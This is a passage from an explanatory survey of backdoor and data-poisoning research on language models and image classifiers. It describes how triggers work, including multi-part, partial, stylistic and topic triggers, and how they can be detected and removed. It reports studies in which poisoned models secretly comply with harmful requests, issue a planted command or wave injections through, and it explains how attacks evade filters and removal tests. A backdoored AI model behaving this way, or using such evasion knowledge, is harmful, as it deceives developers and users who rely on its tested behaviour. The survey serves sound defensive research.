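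Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command. None did so on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line tasks. When the rare string was removed from its test prompts or replaced by a neutral identifier, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. Unpoisoned models never issued it, with or without a trigger. Scores on general-ability benchmarks would not have given a developer reason for suspicion either, since they averaged 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

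Hu and colleagues describe no matching removal test for the file paths, in which the same requests would name an unrelated folder. Those requests asked the agent to set up software, sometimes with a remote script. The researchers had excluded requests to download or install things from the rare-string prompts because these might set off the backdoor on their own. Some of the 92.7% may therefore depend on the kind of request as well as on the path.

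The effect of model size is also less settled than the table suggests. In experiments from October 2025, Anthropic tested 300 texts with and without a trigger and found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked almost equally well at every size. Its larger models were trained on far more text, while Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same amount. The two studies also tested different behaviours, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

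### Two markers, either of which is enough

A removal test can also fail to reveal a marker because a second marker cues the same label. Suppose an attacker has planted a date and a formatting tag, and a complaint contains both. The table shows the model's output under two possible rules.

| Markers left in the complaint | Rule: either is enough | Rule: both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Date and tag | Positive | Positive |
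| Tag only | Positive | Negative |
| Date only | Positive | Negative |
| Neither | Negative | Negative |

If either marker is enough to trigger the label, deleting only the date or only the tag from a complaint that has both doesn't change the model's answer. A tester who deletes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model ignores both, although deleting them together changes the answer. Adding each marker separately to an unmarked complaint would show that the model responds to both. If the model requires both markers, adding one alone has no effect, but deleting either one from a complaint that has both restores the right answer.

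Models can easily learn several markers that work independently. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in the same training data, each in 150 falsely labelled items. In Llama-3.2-3B, the triggers had success rates of 88.2%, 90.2% and 91.5%, each within 1.3 points of its rate when it was the only trigger planted. "Tom Jerry", which was not planted, had a rate of 21%, about the model's normal error rate. The researchers tested the triggers one at a time, so they didn't test what happens when one of several is deleted from a text. Still, if a text contained both "James Bond" and "Martin King", the attack should work about nine times in ten after either name was deleted.

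Attackers can also build the opposite rule. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when every part of the trigger is present, which makes users less likely to set them off by accident. The parts may be in different messages, since *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation.

With *k* suspected markers, testing every combination takes 2^k versions of each input. A tester can instead test all the markers together, none of them, each one alone, and all but one in turn. Ten markers then take 22 versions instead of 1,024, and the results identify the markers under either rule in the table. They can't identify a mixed rule, such as "the date and the tag, or the country name and the watermark". In that case no marker works alone and removing any single one has no effect, so the tester learns only that something in the set matters.

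### Rules wider than the planted marker

A model can learn a broader rule than the exact trigger string the attacker intended. Raghuram and colleagues poisoned film and business reviews with the phrase "Give your honest opinion." and then tested variations of it. The table shows how often the model called negative reviews positive in two test sets.

| Text added at the end | Short film reviews | Business reviews |
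|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion. | 100% | 100% |
| Give your sincere opinion. | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Give your candid opinion. | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| Give your honest | 90.7% | 50.5% |
| honest opinion | 87.9% | 38.2% |
| Give your opinion | 64.5% | 17.8% |
| Full phrase, unpoisoned model | 16.5% | 4.5% |

These variations matter because a careless edit in a removal test can leave a working trigger behind. If the tester suspected only the word "honest" and deleted it from the marked complaints about films, the model would still get 64.5% of them wrong. Replacing it with "sincere", a seemingly neutral swap, would change almost nothing. Deleting the whole phrase should reduce errors to roughly the rate of an unpoisoned model.

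Fragments of a trigger don't always work. With the trigger "tell me seriously", the success rate on short film reviews fell from 99.2% to 20.9% when only "seriously" remained. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on the trigger "James Bond" and found that the full name succeeded 87% of the time, "James" 43% and "Bond" 41%. Reversing the two words made the trigger much weaker. When they also trained on similar names, "James" alone succeeded up to 71% of the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted triggers often activate backdoors, and that in some models a single token is enough.

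One likely reason is that every poisoned review contains the full phrase, and hardly any clean review contains half of it with a normal label, so the model has little evidence that the label depends on the whole phrase. The protocol for building models with a known shortcut dealt with this by adding one of the two tokens to ordinary items without changing their labels, and an attacker who wants a precise trigger could do the same.

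Evidence is mixed on whether the trigger's position matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position in the prompt made little difference in two backdoored chat models with about 7 billion parameters, and that words other than the planted trigger also produced the harmful behaviour. Raghuram and colleagues poisoned a much smaller model with a phrase at the end of each review. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 68% when they moved the phrase to the start, and to 35% when they placed it at random positions. The models and tasks differed too much to say whether model size explains the different results.

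In the pretraining study, the rule covered a family of strings. Before the last two stages of clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agents responded to 92.2% of requests that contained paths from the poisoned text and 92.0% of requests that contained new paths with the same word. A tester would therefore learn nothing by swapping one such path for another.

Poisoned image classifiers can respond to patches that look nothing like the original trigger. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) studied classifiers poisoned to respond to a coloured patch. They made substitute patches using the finished classifier and some test images, without seeing the original trigger or the training data. In a two-class model, the best substitute succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original trigger. In a five-class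 model, the figures were 89.2% and 72.6%.

The substitutes outperformed the attacker's own patch in all six comparisons, which covered three poisoning methods, two of them clean-label. The comparison favours the substitutes somewhat, because the researchers reported the best of several patches and used only 50 or 200 test images. However, patches made in the same way from clean classifiers caused few errors, so the weakness came from the poisoning. Blocking the attacker's own patch would therefore leave a poisoned classifier open to anyone who could make another. The method applies to patch triggers, but Sun and colleagues note that it can't be used directly on triggers that filter, warp or blend the whole image.

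### Triggers that can't be deleted

Some triggers in text are also properties of the whole input. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks that rewrite a sentence in a particular style or grammatical structure while keeping its meaning. Suppose the trigger is the passive voice, as in "The film was ruined by its ending." The trigger is the way the words are arranged, so the tester can't remove it by deleting a word and has to rewrite the sentence as "Its ending ruined the film."

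Rewriting a passive sentence in the active voice changes its word order and often its length, so the test needs a control, just as deleting a date needed a comparison with deleting a random word. The control is a rewrite that keeps the passive, such as "The movie was spoiled by its ending." If the model's answer changes after the active rewrite but not after the control, the passive is the likely cause. The insertion test instead rewrites active complaints in the passive. In both tests, someone has to check that the rewrite keeps the meaning, and therefore the correct label.

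Topics are harder because removing the topic removes much of the content. A complaint about a shipwreck film has no exact counterpart without the shipwreck. The tester can sometimes replace a name and leave the rest alone, but otherwise has to compare groups of different reviews. Repeating the comparison on a clean control model then shows how much of the difference comes from the topic itself. Suppose the suspect model mislabels as positive 30% of complaints about films set at sea and 5% of other complaints, a gap of 25 points. If the control's figures are 8% and 5%, 3 of those points probably reflect reviews that are harder to judge, leaving 22 to explain.

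Some triggers are facts that a text can convey in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast an arbitrary string at the end of a prompt with a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Deleting the number 2028 might not remove the trigger, because the model could still infer the year from a news story or a birthday. A tester would have to write prompts that imply 2028 in different ways, and matching prompts that imply another year.

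A trigger can also combine two such properties. In an example from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor requires a prompt about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, and a calm question about the title of one of the books doesn't activate it. A tester who varied only the topic, using calm questions, would miss the backdoor, so the test needs to cover all four combinations of topic and tone.

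Comparing groups also takes more data than comparing each input with its own edited copy. Suppose a trigger raises the error rate on complaints from 5% to 10%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the trigger only turns right answers into wrong ones, about 150 pairs are enough. With separate groups, the tester needs about 430 complaints in each group.

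## How can a marker be found when nobody knows what it is?

A tester who does not know the marker has to find a candidate before running a removal test. If the training data is available, the tester can count how often each word appears with each label. A tester who has only the finished model has to try possible markers or work backwards from the behaviour that a marker would cause.

### Counting words in the training data

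Entropy alone is a poor guide for this search, because it is zero for any word that occurs with only one label, whether the word occurs 400 times or five. A z-score takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of training items that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those items that have a given label, and p₀ is the base rate, the share of all items with that label. The denominator is the amount by which p̂ would typically vary by chance.

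Suppose half of all reviews are favourable and the date occurs in 400 reviews, all of them favourable. Its z-score is 0.5/√(0.25/400), or 20, which would almost never happen by chance. If the date occurs in only five reviews, all favourable, its z-score is 2.2. A neutral word that occurs in five reviews has a one in 32 chance of appearing only in favourable ones, so among 10,000 such words, about 310 would score as high as the date.

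As with low entropy, a high score doesn't prove that a word is a marker. A word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 80% of them favourable, has a z-score of 19, but it may just be a word of praise. The score doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, so it works for both clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. Clean-label attacks should be easier to find this way, since they need more marked items.

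### A filter for poisoned text

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the z-score as a filter. They calculated it for every word and discarded the training items in which a word with an extreme score occurred with the suspicious label. They set the cut-off at 18 standard deviations from the average score after looking at the scores in preliminary experiments. To catch triggers that aren't words, they applied the same method to grammatical patterns taken from a diagram of each sentence's structure. The default filter checks grammar first and then words.

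They tested it on four datasets: SST-2 (67,349 short film reviews), OLID (11,916 posts labelled offensive or not), AG News (108,000 news items on four topics) and QNLI (100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may answer it). They poisoned 20% of each training set by adding one of three kinds of trigger and a false label. The first trigger was a few rare strings such as "mb", and the second was a fixed sentence. For the third, they rewrote each text to begin with a subordinate clause, as in "when he's charming, he's charming". They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without the filter.

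| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned items missed | Clean items discarded | Attack success before | Attack success after | Rate for a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare strings | 0% | 16.7% | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 0% | 25.3% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2 | Structure | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID | Rare strings | 0% | 15.5% | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
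| OLID | Fixed sentence | 0% | 29.1% | 100% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| OLID | Structure | 1.2% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News | Rare strings | 0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News | Structure | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI | Rare strings | 0% | 22.4% | 100% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 0% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
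| QNLI | Structure | 0.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

The filter caught every item with an inserted string or sentence, and the attack success rate fell to within 1.4 points of an unpoisoned model's rate. The rate remains high on OLID because of ordinary mistakes that an unpoisoned model also makes.

The filter also discarded between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean items. Most of this loss came from the grammar check. Against rare strings, the word check alone caught every poisoned item and discarded at most 3.6% of the clean ones, but a developer who doesn't know the kind of trigger can't tell which check to leave out. These datasets were large enough that losing clean items had little effect on accuracy. When He and colleagues ran the full filter on unpoisoned data, the trained model's accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points.

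Sentence-structure triggers were harder to filter out. On AG News, the z-score filter missed 7.2% of the poisoned items. These made up about 2.6% of the remaining training data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Another method, which compares a text's internal representation in the model with those of trusted clean texts, missed 1.1% of the poisoned items on AG News and cut the success rate to 5.8%. But on SST-2 it missed 80.9% of the structure-triggered items, while the z-score filter missed 0.5%.

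The number of poisoned items that get past the filter seems to matter more than the share it catches. He and colleagues varied the amount of poisoning with the structure trigger and used only the word check. That check works on this trigger too, probably because many of the rewritten texts begin with words like "when" or "if". The table gives their success rates and the approximate number of poisoned items left, calculated from the share missed.

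| Share poisoned | QNLI: items left | QNLI: attack success | SST-2: items left | SST-2: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4.4% | 115 | 38.2% |
| 5% | 35 | 5.3% | 24 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 50 | 7.2% | 34 | 23.9% |
| 20% | 100 | 19.6% | 162 | 37.3% |

On QNLI, the word check caught about the same share of poisoned items at 5% and 20% poisoning. But at 20% it missed about three times as many poisoned items, and the attack worked better.

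The cut-off can miss very small attacks. In a balanced dataset, a marker that occurs n times, always with the same label, has a z-score of √n. Chance gives the scores of neutral words a standard deviation of about 1, and words that are relevant to the label widen the spread, so a marker needs more than 300 occurrences to pass a cut-off of 18. Even 1% of SST-2 is over 670 items, but Raghuram and colleagues planted a working backdoor in the same collection with 17 falsely labelled reviews. A new word that occurred only in those reviews would have a z-score of about 4. A lower cut-off would catch it but also discard many more clean items.

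The filter also has to count the right kind of feature. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the rare-string attack succeeded 100% of the time, probably because a string inserted at random has different neighbours in each text. Counting single words caught common trigger words as well as rare ones. The dates in the film-review experiments would pose a different problem because they usually differed from review to review, so each one might occur only a few times. A developer would have to count "any date" as one feature, which requires some idea of what to look for.

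### Ranking the words that a model relies on

A tester with a trained model and some texts that may contain the marker can use a salience method to score each word by its importance to the model's output. If the same irrelevant word scores highest in many texts, it is a good candidate for a removal test.

Bastings and colleagues compared four families of these methods on their models with planted tokens, where they knew which words should rank first. Three of the methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. The simplest uses the length of the gradient as the word's score, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's numbers. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the output changes,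 and fits a linear model to the results, so it amounts to many small removal tests.

They scored each method by its precision. For a one-token marker, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranked first. For a two-token marker, it is the average share of the top two places that the planted tokens filled. The table shows the range of precision across the datasets for one good configuration of each method.

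| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT but did badly on LSTMs, the older design. Gradient times input worked perfectly on LSTMs when the marker was a single token, but poorly on BERT in every test. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because shortcut connections link its layers. LIME was the most consistent across the two designs, but it needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text to work well.

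Small choices also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. A tester should therefore plant a known marker in a model of the same design and check that the chosen method finds it. The planted marker should have more than one token, since a perfect score on single tokens didn't guarantee a good one on pairs. Each model was trained only once, and today's language models are far larger than BERT, so the methods may rank differently in other models.

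Mateos Salles and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation, based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in a text against each other. They calculated the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when most of the weight falls on a few words. In one example from their smallest model, the entropy was 6.90 bits for a review with planted dates and 7.60 bits for a review of the other class without dates. In all their comparisons, the marked class had less than 95% of the entropy of the unmarked one. They suggest investigating any dataset where one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

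A difference in text length could produce the same gap. A model that spread its attention evenly over 194 tokens would have an entropy of 7.60 bits, and one that spread it evenly over 119 tokens would have 6.90 bits. With evenly spread attention, a class would fall below the 95% level if its texts were about a quarter shorter. A tester should therefore compare texts of equal length and run the same check on a clean control model to see how often it raises a false alarm. Bastings and colleagues, citing earlier work, also note that attention may be a weak guide to what determines the output. The rule is best used to decide which datasets to examine first.

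### Trying a list of candidate triggers

Someone who downloads a finished model often has neither the training data nor any inputs with the marker. One option is to run insertion tests with a list of plausible triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests this on adapters that label prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to an AI system. A poisoned adapter labelled injections as harmless when they contained the trigger, a citation of an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards).

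The study tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. For each adapter, it put each of 21 candidate phrases in front of 60 injections and recorded how often the adapter classified the injections as harmless. It then calculated the average rate over all the phrases, which reveals a backdoor that responds to many of them, and the gap between the highest rate and the average, which reveals a backdoor that responds to only one or two.

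| Candidate phrases | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger left out, five other RFC citations kept | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations left out | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The tester therefore needed something similar to the trigger, but not the exact trigger. In an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.44 with the full list and 0.05 without the RFC citations. The shortest list missed only adapters with weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those levels, the trigger worked only 31% to 56% of the time on average. The list still caught stronger backdoors because they also responded slightly to citations of other technical standards.

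That safety margin depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a phrase of common words claiming an administrator's authority, the backdoor responded to no other category of phrase on the list, and the gap statistic failed completely. But with the RFC trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, leaving the RFC citations off the list made almost no difference, because the adapters had learned to respond mainly to the citation's first word, "per", and other phrases on the list also began with "per".

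None of the four clean adapters raised a false alarm, but the thresholds were set just above their scores. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms out of four would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%. The threshold for the gap was also very low, at 0.025, so an adapter would exceed it by wrongly calling two of the 60 injections harmless after one phrase and making no other mistakes. The same thresholds correctly classified seven adapters for a larger Qwen model and four for Llama, but only two of those 11 were clean.

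### Searching the vocabulary

A longer list is more likely to contain the trigger, and a tester can even try every token in the model's vocabulary. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this search on a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests, label such requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden and a slangy writing style.

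In this benchmark, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain that the defender needs to know the behaviour because models contain many harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for every unusual response would therefore produce a great many false alarms.

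For the vocabulary search, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the searches failed because the backdoor itself barely worked.

A real defender couldn't expect results this good, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a particular one less than a fifth of the time. Trying all 128,000 on 150 prompts would take about 19 million answers for each position. Searching for a phrase of several words would take far more, and testing a list of tokens wouldn't cover a trigger that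 is a style of writing.

False hits were common. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank there was uninformative. In another test on a model of that size, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway. A defender could reasonably refuse to deploy it without finding the trigger.

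To separate triggers from other tokens that also suppress refusal, they measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on the input and the weights together. The measure is the size of the second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where B is the strength of the internal refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input. They then took the ratio of its value with a candidate token to its value without one. A trigger that bypasses the normal refusal mechanism should make the ratio small, while a token that only weakens refusal should leave it closer to 1. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and almost none of the planted triggers. Elsewhere the paper gives the ratio cut-off as 0.70, so the best value is still unclear.

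Backdoors also showed up in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoored models' scores differed by up to 10 points from those of matching models trained without the poison, while average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. But a defender in this benchmark has no matching clean model, so they can't measure the difference directly.

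### Working backwards from the behaviour

Trigger inversion needs no list. It starts from the unwanted output and adjusts a candidate input step by step until the model produces that output. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods. One, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's gradients to build a five-token ending that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, and nothing in the search favored the attacker's string over those.

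In the companion post, a scan that combined the second-derivative measure with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the triggers, while two of the inversion methods recovered 0%. The scan's task was easier because it chose from a set of candidates, whereas the inversion methods had to build a string from scratch.

An earlier and much larger programme viewed inversion more favourably. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether a detector could tell if someone had tampered with a model. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluation teams ran them on models they had kept hidden. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that inversion was arguably the most successful approach in these competitions, especially as the models grew larger, though it took a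 lot of computation.

The difference is partly due to what counted as success. TrojAI's detectors had to decide whether a model contained a backdoor, and any string or patch that works suspiciously well is evidence of one. *ToxScreen* counts only finding the planted trigger as a success. TrojAI also began with image classifiers and other smaller models. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They found that methods developed for images often failed on text.

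The other main approach in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had similar models for comparison, but it did much worse on larger ones. In the adapter study, for example, one measure of how unevenly training had changed the adapter's layers separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poison did.

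TrojAI also found working triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may label any grassy image as a cow, and an attacker can exploit that rule like any other backdoor. These natural trojans are false alarms for a detector meant to identify tampering, but the same search can help developers who want a reliable model find them, and they are worth fixing.

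### Removing parts of each input

A last option is to skip the search for a general trigger and test each input as it arrives. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, automate the removal test in this way for images. Their method, TRIM, needs only the classifier's answers:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into regions, and TRIM sets aside any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
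2. TRIM removes one of the remaining regions at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and runs the classifier again.
3. If the answer changes, TRIM flags the region.
4. It then removes all the flagged regions from the original image together and uses the classifier's new answer.

TRIM also stores a description of each region it has tested so it doesn't have to test similar ones. After 1,000 images, it had to fill in only 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 images and 28% in a set of larger photographs. This matters because the better of its two filling methods takes about six seconds per region.

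Across five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%. On the larger photographs, the average fell from 78.5% to 5.1%, although one of the five attacks there had hardly worked even without TRIM. Both sets of tests used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested four harder kinds.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | False alarms |
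|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches | 91.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Parts spread over the image | 88.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Different pattern in each image | 98.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Object that fits the scene | 91.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Detection accuracy was mostly above 80% when the researchers varied the share of poisoned training images from 5% to 20%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is a problem when triggers are rare. If ten out of 10,000 images contain a trigger and TRIM detects nine of them, it also flags about 500 harmless images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images contain a trigger. False alarms can also make correct answers wrong, because the flagged region may be needed to classify the image correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on the larger photographs.

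Removing regions one at a time fails if either of two patches can trigger the label alone, as with the date and the formatting tag. The low success rate with two patches suggests that one of them usually mattered more in these tests. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss patches that make no difference on their own. TRIM would also have trouble with a faint pattern over the whole picture, since no small region contains the trigger.

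## Which ways of cleaning data or retraining break the link between marker and label?

Suppose 400 of a developer's 500 favourable reviews contain the date, and none of the 500 unfavourable ones do. The developer could rewrite the reviews to remove the date, add the date to unfavourable reviews, retrain the finished model to ignore it, or delete the suspect reviews.

If rewriting or deletion removes 90% of the dates, the 40 dated reviews that remain are all favourable, so the label's entropy among dated reviews is still zero. Adding the date to 400 unfavourable reviews raises that entropy to 1 bit, so the date no longer reveals the label. Retraining the model to ignore the date changes only how the model responds and leaves the original data unchanged.

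### Rewriting the text

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested paraphrasing on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews. They inserted one token into each of the 8,530 training reviews, using a different token for each class. They then had a language model paraphrase the reviews, without telling it to keep or drop the tokens, and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the result. To test it, they added the tokens to unmarked test reviews and measured how often this made the model give the wrong label. Paraphrasing cut that rate from 50.1% to 18.8%.

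The first figure is about as high as it could be, because half of the test reviews already belong to the token's class, so a model that always predicted that class would be wrong only on the other half. The second figure, 18.8%, may be close to the lowest possible, because DistilBERT misclassified about 20% of test reviews even after training on unmarked data. The 18.8% probably includes such ordinary errors, since the rate was between 17.9% and 21.5% for every kind of token. If so, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the marker's effect.

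The paraphrasing models kept 3% to 7% of HTML tags and 19% to 21% of country names, but the country names still worked no better than the tags. This is probably because, as in the two-weight model, about four fifths of the reviews had lost their marker, which made the model learn the content.

Paraphrasing keeps country names more often because it is supposed to preserve meaning, and a language model can read a stray name as part of that meaning. In one example, the researchers added "Argentina" to the end of a review that called a film an "effective but too-tepid biopic", and the paraphrase began "This biographical movie about Argentina". In another, the paraphrase turned the colour "Aquamarine" into the film's title. A date at the end of a third review didn't fit into the content in this way, and the paraphrase left it out.

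In a second set of experiments, the researchers used names and numbers such as "Shakespeare", "Houston" and "10%". On average, Mistral-7B kept 67% of these tokens, Llama-3-8B 57%, Qwen2-7B 47% and Gemma-7B 15%. Gemma often produced fragments and stray instructions instead of paraphrases, so its low figure doesn't make it a better cleaner.

They then chose eight combinations of tokens, dataset and paraphrasing model in which more than 75% of the tokens survived. They marked 70% of the training reviews before paraphrasing, so roughly half still had a marker afterwards. Adding the opposite class's token to each test review changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of the model's answers. These rates are not directly comparable with the 18.8%, because here every test review received a token that contradicted its label. But they are close to the maximum, because the model already misjudged some reviews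 and the token couldn't make those answers wrong. In most of the eight cases, the marker overrode almost every correct answer, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

Grammar correction removed even fewer markers. Mateos Salles and colleagues tried two automatic correctors, separately and together, and between 69.5% and 95.1% of the tokens remained. A corrector changes only what is ungrammatical, and apparently a misplaced "Harvard" often doesn't register as an error. The researchers did not train models on the corrected text, but after paraphrasing, this level of survival was enough for the markers to work.

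Paraphrasing can also make a model worse at its real task. When the researchers trained on paraphrased reviews and tested on original ones, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for one model but fell by 3.7 for DistilBERT and 19.3 for a third. And if an attacker has added the date to complaints and labelled them "positive", paraphrasing may remove the date but won't correct the labels.

### Adding the marker to the other classes

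Instead of finding every copy of the marker, a developer can add it to items whose correct label differs from the one the marker predicts. To do this, the developer needs correctly labelled items and must know what the marker looks like, how to reproduce it, and how often it already occurs in each class.

Adding the marker to items at random is simpler but less thorough. In the example above, adding the date to a random half of the reviews would put it in 90% of the favourable ones and 50% of the unfavourable ones. A dated review would then have a 64% chance of being favourable, which is little help to a model. But an undated review would have an 83% chance of being unfavourable, so the absence of the date would still be a useful cue. To remove both cues, the date must be equally common in the two classes.

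*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) tested random addition on images. The researchers inspected photographs of skin lesions by hand and found that black frames and ruler marks could mislead a classifier, as surgical ink did in the Heidelberg study. They added frames and rulers to the training images at random, and did the same with eyeglasses in a set of faces labelled by gender. After this training, the error rate didn't rise significantly, and the number of images that switched class in bias tests fell by a factor of between two and more than fifty. This wide range suggests that success depends heavily on the marker and the model.

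The same idea works against a backdoor if the developer knows the trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on images that contained the trigger but had correct labels. The original trigger's success rate fell to about chance, but the method failed against triggers that differ from image to image.

The researchers then looked for other ways to set off the same backdoor. They measured the average shift that the trigger causes in a network's internal representation of an image, and searched for small pixel changes that push an image in the same direction. The network still assigned these altered images to the attacker's class more than 90% of the time. Small changes tailored to each image can fool ordinary classifiers too, and a standard method for making such changes did about as well, so the success rate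 alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues found stronger evidence that it did: both methods could move images in the backdoor's direction. A developer who tests only the original trigger after retraining could therefore overestimate how well the repair worked.

Clean items *without* the marker don't break the link, and the homeopathic-learning experiments showed that they can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 items barely changed the attack's success rate. None of those items contained the trigger, so none contradicted the rule.

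### Training the model to ignore the marker

A developer who already has a backdoored model may prefer to repair it. One common approach, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to give poisoned items the attacker's label. But lowering one label's score raises the relative scores of the others. In a four-topic news classifier, a trigger that used to make the model label every article "sports" may now make it choose "business". This is called trigger shifting, and a test that counts only "sports" answers will miss it.

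Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In effect, they turn the insertion test into a training objective. Their method has five steps:

1. Find likely poisoned items by grouping the training texts according to the model's internal representations and looking for small, tight clusters.
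2. Reconstruct the trigger from those items. It may be an unusually common word, a phrase or a sentence structure.
3. Take clean texts with correct labels and make a copy of each with the trigger added.
4. Run the model on both versions and calculate a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat for ten passes through the clean data.

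The loss has four parts:

L = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 L_rep + 0.05 L_reg.

L_clean is the usual error on the clean texts. L_pred measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the two versions, and L_rep measures how much its internal representations differ. L_reg is the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, which discourages large changes to the rest of the model.

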